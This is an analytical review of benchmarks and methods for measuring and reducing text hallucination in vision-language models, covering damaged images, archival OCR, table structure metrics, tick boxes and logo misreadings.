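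This formula penalises invented letters only lightly. A model that returns "Beautiful" for the damaged image has invented two of the nine letters, so its final text still scores 1 − 2/9, or 78%.

It can even rank a hallucinated reading above a correct one. Suppose the scorer treats every unmarked character as one that the model considers clear. The correct but unmarked "150mg" then scores as follows:

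- Clear characters: the truth is "10g", which is two edits away, so the score is 1 − 2/5, or 60%.
- Unclear characters: the truth is "5m" and the model marked nothing, so the score is 0.
- Final text: 100%.

The mean is 53%. For the invented "15mg", the clear characters are "5mg", one edit away, so the clear score is 75%. The image has no partly hidden characters and the model marked none, so both strings are empty and the unclear score is 100%. The final text scores 75%, so the mean is 83%.

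The team does not explain how its scorer handles unmarked answers, and the real scorer may be stricter. InternVL3-78B averaged 7.04, less than half the score of the smaller InternVL3-38B. A large model is unlikely to read that badly, so the scorer probably gave little credit to answers in the wrong format.

### Training a model to leave gaps

The team first trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on worked examples. To build them, the team made images of words in random fonts with varying damage, and used TextOCR, an existing collection of photographs, to find the position of each character. GPT-4o wrote a description of each image, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that can't take images, used the description to write out a chain of reasoning. The team paired that reasoning with the original image and trained the VLM on the full set of examples five times.

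The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the better ones more likely. The team used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and a program gives answer i a reward rᵢ. GRPO compares that reward with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation.

If four answers score 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.21. The best answer gets an A of about +1.4, the worst about −1.4, and the other two 0. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive A and lowers the probability of those with a negative A. A penalty keeps the model from moving too far from its starting point.

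He and colleagues give the reward as

F = Σᵢ fᵢ(Aᵢ, Gᵢ) × (1 − Σⱼ gⱼ(Aⱼ, Gⱼ)).

In this formula, A is the model's output (not the A above) and G is the correct answer. The fᵢ terms use edit distance to compare the clear characters, the unclear characters and the final text, and the gⱼ terms compare counts. In the "Beautiful" example, six letters are legible, one is partly hidden and two are unrecognisable, so a model that reported nine legible letters would presumably lose reward.

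The team doesn't define g precisely. Its pseudocode leaves out the count term and adds only the three similarities, with weights c₁, c₂ and c₃, whose values the team doesn't give. This difference matters to anyone trying to reproduce the result, because if the count errors in the formula added up to more than 1, the second factor would turn negative and a better transcription would earn a lower reward.

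An ablation, which removes parts of a method to see what each contributes, tested the reward. The first row below is for the model after supervised training alone.

| Training | Clear | Unclear | Final text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised examples only | 49.65 | 57.25 | 49.72 |
| Then reward for clear characters only | 50.64 | 44.15 | 53.34 |
| Then reward for final text only | 51.06 | 54.06 | 54.24 |
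| Then all rewards | 55.45 | 61.34 | 57.35 |

Rewarding only the clear characters lowered the score on the unclear ones by 13 points, and left the model with a lower overall average than it had before reinforcement learning (49.4 against 52.2). Apparently, a model gets worse at marking damage when it isn't rewarded for doing so. The ablation did not test rewarding the unclear characters alone, so it doesn't show whether the other two rewards are needed.

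The training did little harm to ordinary reading. On OCRBench questions with undamaged images, the trained model scored 180 on scenes, 179 on documents and 183 on key information, compared with 181, 181 and 182 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

### What the 28 points measure

These are the average scores for GPT-4o (November 2024 version), Gemini 2.5 Pro and the trained model. All three are old by late-2026 standards.

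| Test questions | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Trained 7B model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OCRBench | 29.33 | 55.12 | 63.05 |
| Receipts | 27.11 | 26.89 | 58.09 |
| Cards | 39.33 | 40.47 | 53.83 |
| Overall | 30.21 | 35.03 | 58.05 |

The claimed gain of 27.84 points is the overall difference between the trained model and GPT-4o. The difference between the trained model and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest competitor, is 23.02 points.

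Most of the lead over Gemini comes from the receipts. The team doesn't state how it weighted the three groups, but the published averages fit weights of about 18% for OCRBench, 60% for receipts and 22% for cards. The trained model beat Gemini by 31 points on receipts but only 8 on OCRBench. Its reinforcement learning also used part of WildReceipt, and the team doesn't say whether it kept those receipts out of the test set.

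The trained model also had the advantage of having practised the answer format, with rewards based on the same kinds of score as the test. The other models had to produce an unfamiliar notation, and the June 2025 version of the paper does not print the instruction they received. On undamaged key-information questions, GPT-4o scored 163 and the trained model 183, but on the damaged OCRBench questions the trained model scored more than twice as high as GPT-4o. Some of that larger difference surely comes from GPT-4o filling in missing text, but some must come from it reading damaged characters correctly without marking them, as it did with a partly hidden 2 in "224mg".

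Copying errors make the comparison with other models less certain too. The results list the smallest Qwen2.5-VL as 8B, and all 16 of its figures are identical to those for the 72B model. If the 8B row is the 7B starting model and its average of 21.53 is right, supervised training added 31 points and reinforcement learning another 6. If the figures belong to the 72B model, the size of the improvement is unknown. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3-78B also share all four of their card scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet have the same final-text score on cards, 26.77, although Gemini's other two card scores are about 47. If Gemini's final-text score should also be about 47, its overall average would rise by only about 1.5 points, which would hardly change the ranking.

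The training's rewards favoured marking damage, and in a published example the trained model left a gap in "5_.1g", which Qwen had completed as "54.1g", so these results don't mean the training failed. But even the trained model scored only 55% on clear characters. It may be marking many legible characters as damaged, which would create a lot of unnecessary checking.

A direct test would give every model the same worked examples of the notation, then count how often each model writes a character where the image shows none and how often it leaves a gap where the character is legible. Without these counts, the name "hallucination-free accuracy" is misleading, because the metric is an average of string similarities.

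### Natural damage and newer models

*Hawkeye* (Tang and Shin, 2026) tested much newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, on natural blur. Tang and Shin asked 244 people to photograph or film objects with text on them. In the videos, people started close up and walked backwards for about eight seconds, so the first frame supplied the correct text for the later, illegible ones. The median text height fell from 28.0 pixels in the first frame to 10.9 in the last. Reading began to degrade at about 20 pixels in these videos, but at about 5 pixels for clean digital text.

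Newer models therefore still have trouble with small, blurred text, at least when they view the image only once. Tang and Shin wanted a model fast enough for smart glasses, so they did not allow zooming in, cropping or long reasoning. GPT-6 Astra might read more than this result shows if it were allowed to do these things.

Tang and Shin trained their own model, Hawkeye, to infer illegible words from context, which is the opposite of the ByteDance model's purpose. They started from Qwen3-VL and also used supervised training followed by GRPO. The 8-billion-parameter version was the best of all the models on the held-out videos. Tang and Shin want a model to recognise "Dosage" on a blurred medicine bottle even when the "D" and "g" are indistinguishable. That works for a heading because few other words would fit, but many different numbers could follow it.

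Hawkeye's reward shows how training can encourage guesses. It is an F1 score that ignores word order:

F1 = 2 × correct words / (words in the output + words in the truth).

If a model correctly reads eight of a label's ten words and stops there, it scores 16/18, or 88.9%. If it guesses a ninth word, it scores 18/19 (94.7%) when right and 16/19 (84.2%) when wrong. Guessing raises the expected score whenever the guess has more than a 44% chance of being right, so the reward encourages some guesses that are more likely wrong than right. Writing "illegible" would count as a wrong word. This reward is reasonable for helping someone find the right jar in a kitchen, but not for copying an identity number.

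Tang and Shin told participants not to film personal information, including mail, bills and prescription pills, so their data can't establish how models handle blurred or covered identity cards, receipts and prescriptions. Food and drink packaging made up the largest share of the data.

Two other 2026 benchmarks ask for refusals. In *Beyond Blind Compliance* (2026), some questions depend on text that is cropped, redacted, or unreliable because of blur, glare or low resolution. The model should recognise this and say that it can't answer the question as given. Refusals of whole questions are easier to score than marks on individual characters, but they leave out the characters the model could read. If a model refuses to transcribe a card number because one digit is illegible, a clerk has to read the whole number instead of checking that digit.

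*How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) has two types of question about blurred labels in scientific figures. In one, the label cannot be recovered, and the model should say so. In the other, the model can and should work out the label, for example by matching colours in a legend. KIE-HVQA does not make this distinction. If a stain covers the total on a receipt but every price and the tax are visible, a transcription should leave the total blank, but an assistant could reasonably calculate it and explain that it had done so. In the figure test, GPT-4o proposes which labels are recoverable, so its mistakes could lead to errors in the expected answers.

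Studies of business documents found that models also invent text when the problem is something other than simulated blur. *UNIKIE-BENCH* (2026) notes that models may confidently supply a field's value even when a redaction covers it. In *CC-OCR V2* (2026), models often invented plausible text for unclear seals, and they made many omissions and substitutions on crumpled and blurred documents. These observations come from error examples, so they don't give a rate of invention. The omissions matter because a model could stop inventing text and still drop a line from a creased receipt without marking the loss.

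It is still unknown whether the ByteDance gain carries over to natural damage or newer models. He et al. tested only simulated damage, and Hawkeye's score doesn't reward a correct refusal. Better scores on standard benchmarks would not answer the question either because, as Gardella et al. point out, many of those benchmarks consist mainly of clean, modern pages.

Accuracy tests that compare a model's output with the full original text can penalise the model for leaving an unreadable passage blank, because a correct guess would score higher. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) compared 51 models on 1,475 pages, each in a clean version, a digitally damaged version and a real capture. Two people reviewed 492 pages whose shape suggested that the text might be too small, and found 83 real captures that they could not reliably check against the transcription. Removing those 83 raised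 every model's score on real captures, by 2.32 points on average.

Judging image quality separately is a simpler task. *FCMBench* (2026), which covers documents for credit applications, asks models to name an image's main fault, such as poor focus. *Edges Before Embeddings* (2026) uses a small separate detector to check for blur before the image reaches the VLM. Either approach could prompt a request for a new photograph, but a sharp picture of a card with a thumb over one digit would pass a focus check.

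## Missing passages, invented names and misread tables on whole pages

Archives hold millions of pages that are hard to read even though nobody blurred or covered them on purpose. The Berrutti Archive in Uruguay has more than 3 million of these pages, mostly from typewritten reports by government agencies under the military dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. Historians and human rights investigators use records like these to identify victims, so a wrong name in a transcription can do harm. In July 2026, Gardella and colleagues published a comparison of traditional OCR software and VLMs on 175 pages from this archive.

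### Good on most pages, very bad on some

The scans come from microfilm and are pure black and white, with heavy noise and overlapping marks. The team tested 18 configurations: four traditional recognisers, ten VLMs built for documents, and three general-purpose VLMs, with one of these, Qwen 3.6, tested both with and without reasoning. Because the archive is sensitive, the team used only models it could run locally, so the results don't cover GPT, Gemini or Claude.

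Every model that accepts a free-form instruction received the same one, which was to keep the original spelling, dates and numbers, not to invent missing text, and to write "[ilegible]" (Spanish for "illegible") only where the text was unreadable. Models with a fixed instruction used that instead, so they did not receive these rules.

These are some of the error rates, in per cent:

| Model | Type | Median CER | Mean CER | Mean WER |
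| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.6, reasoning | General VLM | 1.72 | 11.17 | 15.12 |
| Qwen 3.6, no reasoning | General VLM | 2.01 | 9.19 | 18.58 |
| Surya-OCR | Document VLM | 4.00 | 8.87 | 19.13 |
| DeepSeek-OCR2 | Document VLM | 6.20 | 22.45 | 43.65 |
| DocTR | Traditional | 5.74 | 10.23 | 31.43 |
| Tesseract | Traditional | 11.86 | 20.92 | 41.21 |

Qwen 3.6 in reasoning mode had the lowest median CER, 1.72%, so on at least half of the pages it got fewer than 2 characters in 100 wrong. Its mean was 11.17% because it did much worse on other pages. The best 88 pages had a CER of 1.72% or less, so the other 87 must have averaged at least 20.7%. A few near-total failures could produce a similar mean. For example, 155 pages at 2% and 20 pages at 82% have a mean of 11.1%. Someone who checked five random pages from that batch would have a 54% chance of seeing only pages at 2%.

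In Gardella and colleagues' tests, 12 of the 14 VLM configurations had a lower mean WER than DocTR, but DocTR had a lower mean CER than 9 of the 14. Presumably DocTR gets single letters wrong in many words, and each of those words then counts as an error. Their conclusion that VLMs consistently had lower error rates than traditional OCR is therefore too strong for mean CER.

### From skipped paragraphs to swapped names

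The team also compared the transcriptions with the pages and found four recurring kinds of failure: missing text, corrected spelling, added text and substituted words.

Some transcriptions left out the beginning, the end or a passage in the middle. Others started well and then got stuck repeating the same text, often where the page had a long run of dots. Both failures raise CER. Skipping 40% of a page's characters gives a CER of at least 40%, and enough repetition pushes it above 100%. These failures probably account for most of the difference between the mean and median CER, since the others usually change only a few words.

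VLMs also corrected the typists' spelling inconsistently, although the shared instruction was not to correct it at all. Qwen 3.6 in reasoning mode, for example, corrected "avejas" but left "permamentes" as it was. A historian therefore can't assume that the output has either the original spelling or modern spelling throughout. Surya corrected less than the other VLMs, but it often wrote an English word when a Spanish one was unclear. DocTR copied the misspellings, though its ordinary recognition errors changed the text in other places.

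VLMs added text most readily where the page was too damaged to read. In one published example, most of the VLMs wrote plausible words for a patch with no recoverable text, where the right answer was "[ilegible]". The words differed from model to model, which is good evidence that they came from each model's language prior. VLMs also added names to lists of people, even when the print was clear.

Finally, VLMs replaced words with others that fit the sentence but changed its meaning, such as a different person's name or a different country. The original was clearly legible in most of the published cases. These errors are hard to notice because the substitute was usually the same type of thing as the original.

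The error analysis is qualitative. It shows that these failures happen, but the team gives no rates for any of them, so readers can't tell how often Qwen 3.6 changes a name, whether it does so more often than Surya, or what share of all substitutions involved legible print.

### Why a wrong surname hardly changes the CER

On a page of 2,000 characters, replacing a six-letter surname with another six-letter surname takes at most six edits, which adds 0.3 percentage points to the CER. Changing "Medina" to "Molina" takes only two edits and adds 0.1 points, but the record then names a different person.

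The best median CER in the study, 1.72%, amounts to about 34 character errors on a page of that length. Those errors could all be missing accents and commas that wouldn't matter to a historian. A page whose only mistake was a wrong surname would have a CER 17 times lower.

Gardella and colleagues propose annotating the names, dates, identifiers and other key facts on each page, then scoring them separately from the rest. If a page has eight names and the model changes one, the name score is 7 out of 8, or 87.5%, however long the page is. They have not yet built such a test. It would also need to penalise additions, because a model that correctly copies all ten names on a page and invents two more has a recall (the share of real names that it found) of 100%, but a precision (the share of its names that are real) of 83%.

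Some benchmarks already check specific parts of a page. According to the *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026), olmOCR-Bench consists of more than 7,000 pass-or-fail tests on 1,400 PDF pages. *ParseBench* (Zhang, Acosta and colleagues, 2026) uses similar tests on business documents, including checks for missing and unexpected sentences. One of its checks compares how often each digit occurs on the page. This catches a 6 misread as an 8, but not "12 May" misread as "21 May", because both dates contain the same digits.

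### Columns and reading order

A model that transcribes a page also has to turn a two-dimensional layout into a single sequence of words in the right order. Suppose a page has the heading "Released" above Medina and Silva in the left column, and "Detained" above Molina and Torres in the right. A model that reads straight across would write "Released Detained Medina Molina Silva Torres", which gets every word right but no longer shows who was released and who was detained.

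*OmniDocBench* (Ouyang, Qu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that started with 981 pages from nine kinds of document, provides a widely used measure of reading order. It matches the passages in a model's output to those on the page, then compares their order using edit distance divided by length, so a perfect order scores 0. If a page has four paragraphs and the model returns them in the order 1, 3, 2, 4, correcting the order takes two edits, and the error is 2/4, or 0.5.

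Zhang and colleagues instead test each pair of neighbouring sentences. If the four items were sentences, 1 would still come before 2 and 3 before 4, but 2 would no longer come before 3. The model would pass two of the three tests and score 67%.

Some of the original OmniDocBench results for reading order are below. Lower numbers are better.

| Model | One column | Two columns | Three columns | Complex layout |
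| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 0.066 | 0.145 | 0.204 | 0.394 |
| GPT-4o | 0.109 | 0.204 | 0.254 | 0.426 |
| MinerU 0.9.3 (pipeline) | 0.311 | 0.101 | 0.117 | 0.385 |

The two VLMs got worse as the layout became more complicated. MinerU, which finds the blocks on a page before reading them, did better on two and three columns than on one. Ouyang and colleagues attribute its poor single-column score to handwritten pages it could not read. The VLMs also did badly on newspapers, which Ouyang and colleagues attribute to limits on image resolution and text length. GPT-4o's error on newspaper text was 0.751, against 0.171 for MinerU.

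Newer versions have replaced all three systems, so these figures are mainly of historical interest. The reading-order measure also leaves out tables, captions, headers, footers and footnotes. This matters for current models because one could attach a caption to the wrong photograph without lowering its reading-order score.

### A table with every character right

Tables need their own measures because the position of a value determines what it means. Take this invented table of two prisoners:

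| Name | Arrested | Released |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medina | | 4 May |
| Molina | 3 May | |

Suppose a model overlooks the first empty cell and moves the date next to it one place to the left:

| Name | Arrested | Released |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medina | 4 May | |
| Molina | 3 May | |

The model read all the characters correctly and in order, but its output gives 4 May as the date of Medina's arrest, while the page shows that Medina went free that day. Gardella and colleagues remove table separators and extra spaces before scoring, so this output would have a CER of 0% under their method.

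The standard measure of table structure is Tree-Edit-Distance-based Similarity (TEDS), which OmniDocBench also uses. It treats a table as a tree: the table is the trunk, each row is a branch, and each cell is a leaf on its row's branch. The score is

TEDS = 1 − d / max(|T_output|, |T_true|).

Here |T| is the number of parts in a tree and d is the weighted number of changes needed to turn one tree into the other. Adding or removing a part counts as 1. Changing the text in a cell counts as between 0 and 1, depending on how much of the text changes. The prisoner table has 13 parts (one table, three rows and nine cells), and the misplaced date counts as 2 because one cell gains a date and another loses it. TEDS is therefore 1 − 2/13, or 84.6%. If the same mistake occurred once in a table with 50 prisoners, TEDS would be 99.0%.

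Zhang and colleagues propose a different measure, TableRecordMatch, which treats each row as a record and each column heading as the label for a value. It finds the best match between the true rows and the output rows, then scores each pair as

row score = values that agree under the same heading / number of different headings in the two rows.

The table's score is the sum of the row scores divided by the number of rows in the longer table. If empty cells count as values, Medina's row scores 1/3 and Molina's 3/3, so the table scores 67%.

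TableRecordMatch differs most from TEDS when a model gets the headings wrong. Suppose a model swapped "Arrested" and "Released" above 50 otherwise perfect rows. This would reverse the meaning of every date, but TEDS would still be 99.4% because only two cells had changed. TableRecordMatch would be 33%, since only the names would still be under the right heading. TableRecordMatch is much less useful for detecting a single misplaced value. Misplacing Medina's date in a table of 50 prisoners would lower it only to 98.7%, so someone who needs that date can't rely on either score.

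An older measure is based only on which filled cells are next to each other. *Benchmarking Table Extraction from Heterogeneous Scientific PDF Documents* (2025) notes that it can miss errors involving empty cells, such as the one that caused the mistake about Medina.

### How well recent models read tables

Merged cells make tables harder to read because one heading can apply to several columns or rows. In the original OmniDocBench tests, Qwen2-VL-7B had a TEDS of 76.5 out of 100 on tables without merged cells and 60.8 on tables with them. Scores on the benchmark have since risen a lot, although scores from its different versions may not be comparable. *From Diagnosis to Correction* (Xiao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports version 1.6 scores of 94.76 for PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 and 93.42 for MinerU2.5-Pro.

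Xiao and colleagues then collected 916 harder tables. They ran four models on real documents, looked for repeated failures such as missing cells, shifted rows and wrongly merged cells, and chose tables likely to cause them. MinerU2.5-Pro scored highest, at 85.03, and PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 fell to 81.86. The team acknowledges that scores on tables selected this way don't predict performance on ordinary tables. But they do suggest that a score above 93 on the standard benchmark comes partly from easy tables.

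The team also tried to repair the errors automatically. A general-purpose VLM splits large tables, cleans up the image and has the original model read it again. It then draws the resulting table, compares the drawing with the original image and corrects the differences. On a larger set of 1,977 difficult tables, this raised PaddleOCR-VL-1.6's score from 67.50 to 69.41. However, 12.65% of the tables scored lower than before, even though a separate model had checked each proposed change.

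TEDS is a fairly poor guide to whether a table is usable. *Beyond String Matching* (Horn and Keuper, 2026) gives the examples of "1.12" becoming "112" and "−2.8" becoming "2.8", one-character changes that barely affect the score. Harmless formatting differences, however, can lower it considerably. For the paper, three people rated whether the information in 518 extracted tables had survived. TEDS correlated at 0.68 with the average human rating, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Gemma-4-31b, a language model that compared each table with the true version, reached 0.93.

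The human raters saw a list of possible errors prepared by another language model, Claude Opus 4.6. This may have made their ratings more like a language model's, but is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The result also depends on the judge having the true table. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) warns against relying on such scores to improve a table when the judge doesn't have the true one.

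Horn and Keuper used Gemma to score 21 systems on 451 tables from scientific papers, which they placed on 100 new, clean pages. These are seven of the results:

| System | Gemma's score (0–10) | TEDS (0–1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9.55 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.50 | 0.85 |
| Mistral OCR 3 | 8.89 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 8.43 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5 mini | 7.14 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.02 | 0.63 |
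| DeepSeek-OCR | 5.75 | 0.66 |

GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had nearly the same average score, but Sonnet often left out whole tables and extracted others almost perfectly, while GPT-5 mini made partial errors in many tables. A missing table is usually safer than one with errors, because a lookup finds nothing and stops. The Gemini 3 models got full marks on more than 70% of tables. Their remaining errors included changed values and values under the wrong heading, even though the pages were clean and had no scanning damage.

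The ranking was similar for business tables in *ParseBench*. On 503 pages, mostly from insurance and finance, Gemini 3 Flash scored 89.9%, Claude Haiku 4.5 77.2% and GPT-5 Mini 69.8%. The score averages TableRecordMatch with a measure that compares tables as grids, except for tables that TableRecordMatch handles badly. The team set the Gemini and GPT models to minimal reasoning to keep costs low, so they may be able to score higher. A product from LlamaIndex had the top score, 90.7%, but LlamaIndex also built the benchmark, so that result needs an independent check.

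None of these scores measures the share of values that a model attaches to the wrong row. Question-answering tests on tables come closer, because researchers can trace each wrong answer to its cause. *MERIT* (2026) uses the term "locating error" for a value taken from the wrong row, column or heading. Locating errors, misread cells and misjudged colours together caused 167 of 405 wrong answers from Qwen3-VL-8B. A language model assigned most of the causes. In one case, the vision-language model missed the Discovery Channel row and answered that the table did not list the value.

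The share was higher on the tables in *WildTableBench* (2026), where nearly all models made most of their errors by failing to find or read the right cell. Errors in finding the cell rose especially sharply in the weaker models. Checking only whether the quoted number appears in the table would not catch these errors, because the number is in the table but in the wrong cell.

### Tick boxes

A tick's meaning depends entirely on its position, so tick boxes are an extreme case of the same problem. For *Unchecked and Overlooked*, Turski, Chiliński and Borchmann (2025) wrote 579 questions about the boxes in 88 English documents. About half have yes-or-no answers, and the rest ask for one or more of the ticked options. People scored 97.5 out of 100. The best model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, scored 83.2. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 66.7, and Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 59.7. All three models are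 now old.

Models sometimes linked a tick to the wrong label. On one form, "Master's" was ticked as the minimum level of education, but GPT-4o answered "Bachelor's", the option next to it. Another form had "No" marked for whether a job needed additional tasking, but GPT-4o and Gemini both answered "Yes". Models also listed every option on a form as though all of them were ticked. Every word in these answers is printed on the page, but the answers are still hallucinated readings because the marks contradict them.

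The score gives partial credit for similar spelling, which is a strange way to grade a choice between boxes. If the right answer is "married" and the model answers "unmarried", the wrong answer earns 78% of the marks because only two of its nine letters differ. The real error rates may therefore be somewhat higher than they appear from the scores.

A hospital study shows what such errors could mean in practice. In *A Multimodal Pipeline for Clinical Data Extraction*, Schäfer, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) tested automated data extraction on 387 paper reports of suspected reactions to blood transfusions, which staff at a German university hospital had filled in between 2017 and 2024. In one system, a detector located the area with the tick boxes, and Pixtral Large, a VLM from November 2024, picked the ticked items from a list. In a second, the detector found each filled box, PaddleOCR read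 the text next to it, and the system chose the closest item on the list.

| Items on the form | System | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 findings, such as fever | Pixtral Large | 93.21% | 89.24% |
| 24 findings, such as fever | PaddleOCR and matching | 88.27% | 84.39% |
| 13 suspected diagnoses | Pixtral Large | 94.08% | 91.64% |
| 13 suspected diagnoses | PaddleOCR and matching | 89.04% | 85.46% |

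The reports averaged 3.9 findings each, or about 1,500 in total. At these rates, Pixtral would have missed roughly 160 of them and reported about 100 that did not match the hospital's records. An employee compiled those records by hand, so a few of the mismatches may be clerical errors.

Pixtral also did better on forms with faint, corrected or ambiguous marks, reading 21 of 24 correctly, against 16 for the PaddleOCR system. Schäfer and colleagues saw no case of Pixtral turning a severe reaction into a mild one. They suggest using the system as an extra check alongside the two people who already verify each report, which seems sensible given how many findings it missed.

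A detector can also miss boxes, which the VLM then never receives. *AutoFormBench* (2026) tested conventional detectors on forms. One model's tick-box detections were correct 98.1% of the time, but it found only 57.5% of the tick boxes.

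## Logos read as words, and altered logos seen as the originals

A logo can carry information without containing any letters. Most people who see a pair of golden arches think of McDonald's, and VLMs often name the company too.

Whether the name is right depends on the question, as with the picture of a bitten apple. Questions about logos involve three different tasks. The table gives the right answers for a picture of the arches without lettering and a picture of a sports shoe that looks like an Adidas shoe but has four stripes instead of three.

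| Task | Question | Arches without lettering | Shoe with four stripes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transcription | What text does the picture show? | None | None |
| Brand naming | Which brand does the design suggest? | McDonald's | Adidas |
| Authentication | Does the design match the brand's real logo? | Yes | No |

A model that names brands should ignore small differences in a logo, so that it still recognises a worn or badly printed one, but authentication requires detecting those same differences. Even then, the model can only check the design and cannot confirm that a product is genuine, because a counterfeiter can copy a logo exactly.

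A system that checks packaging might treat the symbol and the printed company name as separate evidence. If the VLM confuses transcription with brand naming, and makes up the printed name after recognising the symbol, the system counts the symbol twice.

### Brand names that aren't in the picture

To see how often this happens, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Map Logos to Text via Semantic Entanglement*, tested four models on logos from a public collection called LogoDet-3K. Two annotators sorted the logos into symbols, text, and combinations of the two. For text logos, the score is the share that the model transcribed exactly. For symbol-only logos, it is the share for which the model did not report any text:

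score = 1 − (symbol-only logos for which the model reported text / all symbol-only logos).

These are the results, in per cent:

| Logos | OpenAI o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-VL-235B | LLaVA-1.6 13B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Symbol only | 47.29 | 45.69 | 44.39 | 33.87 |
| Symbol and text | 96.59 | 96.98 | 95.41 | 80.05 |
| Text only | 99.80 | 99.80 | 99.80 | 99.50 |

All four models reported text in more than half of the logos that had none. The small differences between the top three are probably sampling error, since Li and colleagues used 50 to 200 logos per condition, and even 200 logos give an error of about 7 points in either direction. The 99.80% score on text logos can't come from a single run on 200 logos, because one mistake would give 99.50%. It needs about 500 logos or an average over several runs.

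The models may have achieved their near-perfect scores on text logos without reading the letters. A text logo usually spells the brand's name, so a model could recognise "Coca-Cola" from its red script and write the name from memory. A better test would change a letter, as Liu and colleagues did with their "MMOTEL" sign.

The scores on symbol-only logos are hard to interpret. A VLM always answers in text, so scoring required a rule for which answers claimed that the logo itself contained words. The team doesn't state that rule or print the instruction behind the main scores. If "This is the McDonald's logo" counted as a failure, some of the failures were correct answers to the brand-naming question. At least some must have been hallucinated readings, though, because the team reports that models often said the name was visible on the bare arches.

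The team also tried a stricter instruction, "extract only text you can visually read", and reports that models still produced brand names. It doesn't say how often, although the error rate under an unambiguous instruction would be the most useful number for anyone who wants to transcribe text with a VLM.

The team's second attempted fix limited the model's output to words that OCR software had found in the image. The team reports that this failed too, which is puzzling. If the OCR software finds nothing in a picture of the arches, the model should be unable to write "McDonald's". Either the OCR software also detected text that wasn't there, or the limit was not strict. The team nevertheless recommends OCR-guided decoding as a promising remedy.

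### Difficult, round and distorted logos

Li and colleagues describe Hard-60, their set of 60 difficult logos, in two incompatible ways. In the main text, they say that most of the logos contain cursive or decorative lettering that even people find hard to read. In the appendix, they describe them as symbol-only logos in which at least one model had repeatedly reported text. The published examples include both "agnès b." in a handwritten style and an omega sign with a note that no letters are present.

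The scores mean different things under the two descriptions. o3 scored 96.67% on Hard-60, or 58 out of 60. Under the first description, it transcribed 58 logos correctly, and under the second, it correctly reported no text in 58. The first is more likely, because o3 reported text in more than half of the ordinary symbol-only logos and probably would not do so much better on a set chosen for causing that error.

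Colour made little difference to how often models invented text. Round logos scored lowest in all four models, but only 2 to 4 points below irregular ones. The team suggests that models have stronger associations with round logos because many famous brands, especially car makers, use them. That is plausible, but a gap of this size could easily be chance if each group had at most 200 logos. The agreement between models adds little evidence that the gap is real if they all saw the same pictures.

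The team then distorted logos in nine ways. Eight of them, including blurring, mirroring and rotation, hardly affected the scores, and o3 stayed between 97.7% and 98.2% on those eight. The ninth, covering parts of the logo with black rectangles, lowered o3's score to 59.1%, Gemini's to 58.8%, Qwen3-VL's to 57.2% and LLaVA's to 50.6%. The "Total" column appears to leave out the covered logos. For o3 it lists 97.95%, but the average of all nine scores is 93.7%. The other models' totals have the same problem.

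These scores are presumably for logos with text, since symbol-only logos scored below 50% before any distortion. The paper therefore gives no separate figures for its claim that invented names persist when the image is distorted.

The scores are slight evidence that the models recognise whole logos. LLaVA scored 91.2% on both mirrored and sharpened logos. Mirroring makes text much harder to read letter by letter, but a mirrored logo is still easy to recognise.

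The low score on covered logos may partly reflect good behaviour, because an exact-match score penalises a model that reads the visible half of "Google" and leaves a gap for the rest. The paper is also unclear about how much of each logo the rectangles covered. According to the main text, each of up to three rectangles could cover 30% of the logo's area, or 90% in total. According to the appendix, each could be 30% of the logo's height and width, which is 9% of its area, or 27% in total.

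### Removing 32 dimensions from a projector

Li and colleagues examined the projector, the component that turns image features into vectors for the language model, as a possible source of the invented names. They needed access to a model's internals, so they could not use o3 or Gemini. Of the two models with open weights, LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen3-VL-235B, they chose LLaVA-1.6, the oldest of the four models.

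For each symbol-only logo, the projector produces one vector per visual token. The team averaged these into a single vector, z, with d numbers, and recorded y = 1 if LLaVA reported text and y = 0 if it didn't. It then trained a probe, which is a small classifier that tries to predict the model's behaviour from its internal state:

p = σ(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_d z_d + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

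Here p is the predicted probability that LLaVA will report text, each w is a weight the probe learns, and b is a constant. For example, suppose z is the two-dimensional vector (2, 1), the weights are 1.5 and −0.5, and b is −1. The sum is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which σ converts to a probability of 82%.

Training looks for the weights that minimise

average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|).

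The first part is large when the probe makes a confident wrong prediction. The second part penalizes every nonzero weight, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Training therefore reduces most weights to exactly zero and keeps the few dimensions that help most with the prediction, which is why such a probe is called sparse.

The team set the 32 dimensions with the largest absolute weights to zero in every visual token before the language model received them. LLaVA's hallucination rate on symbol-only logos fell by 29.6 percentage points, while its accuracy on text logos fell by 3.2 points. Zeroing 32 random dimensions changed the results by less than 1 point.

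If the starting point was the 66.1% from the main test, LLaVA still reported text in about 36.5% of symbol-only logos after the change. Whether the change is worth making depends on the share of logos that have no text. If p is now that share, and both kinds of error are equally bad, the gain equals the loss when 29.6p = 3.2(1 − p), so p is about 10%. The change would therefore make a company's results worse only if more than about 90% of its logos contained text.

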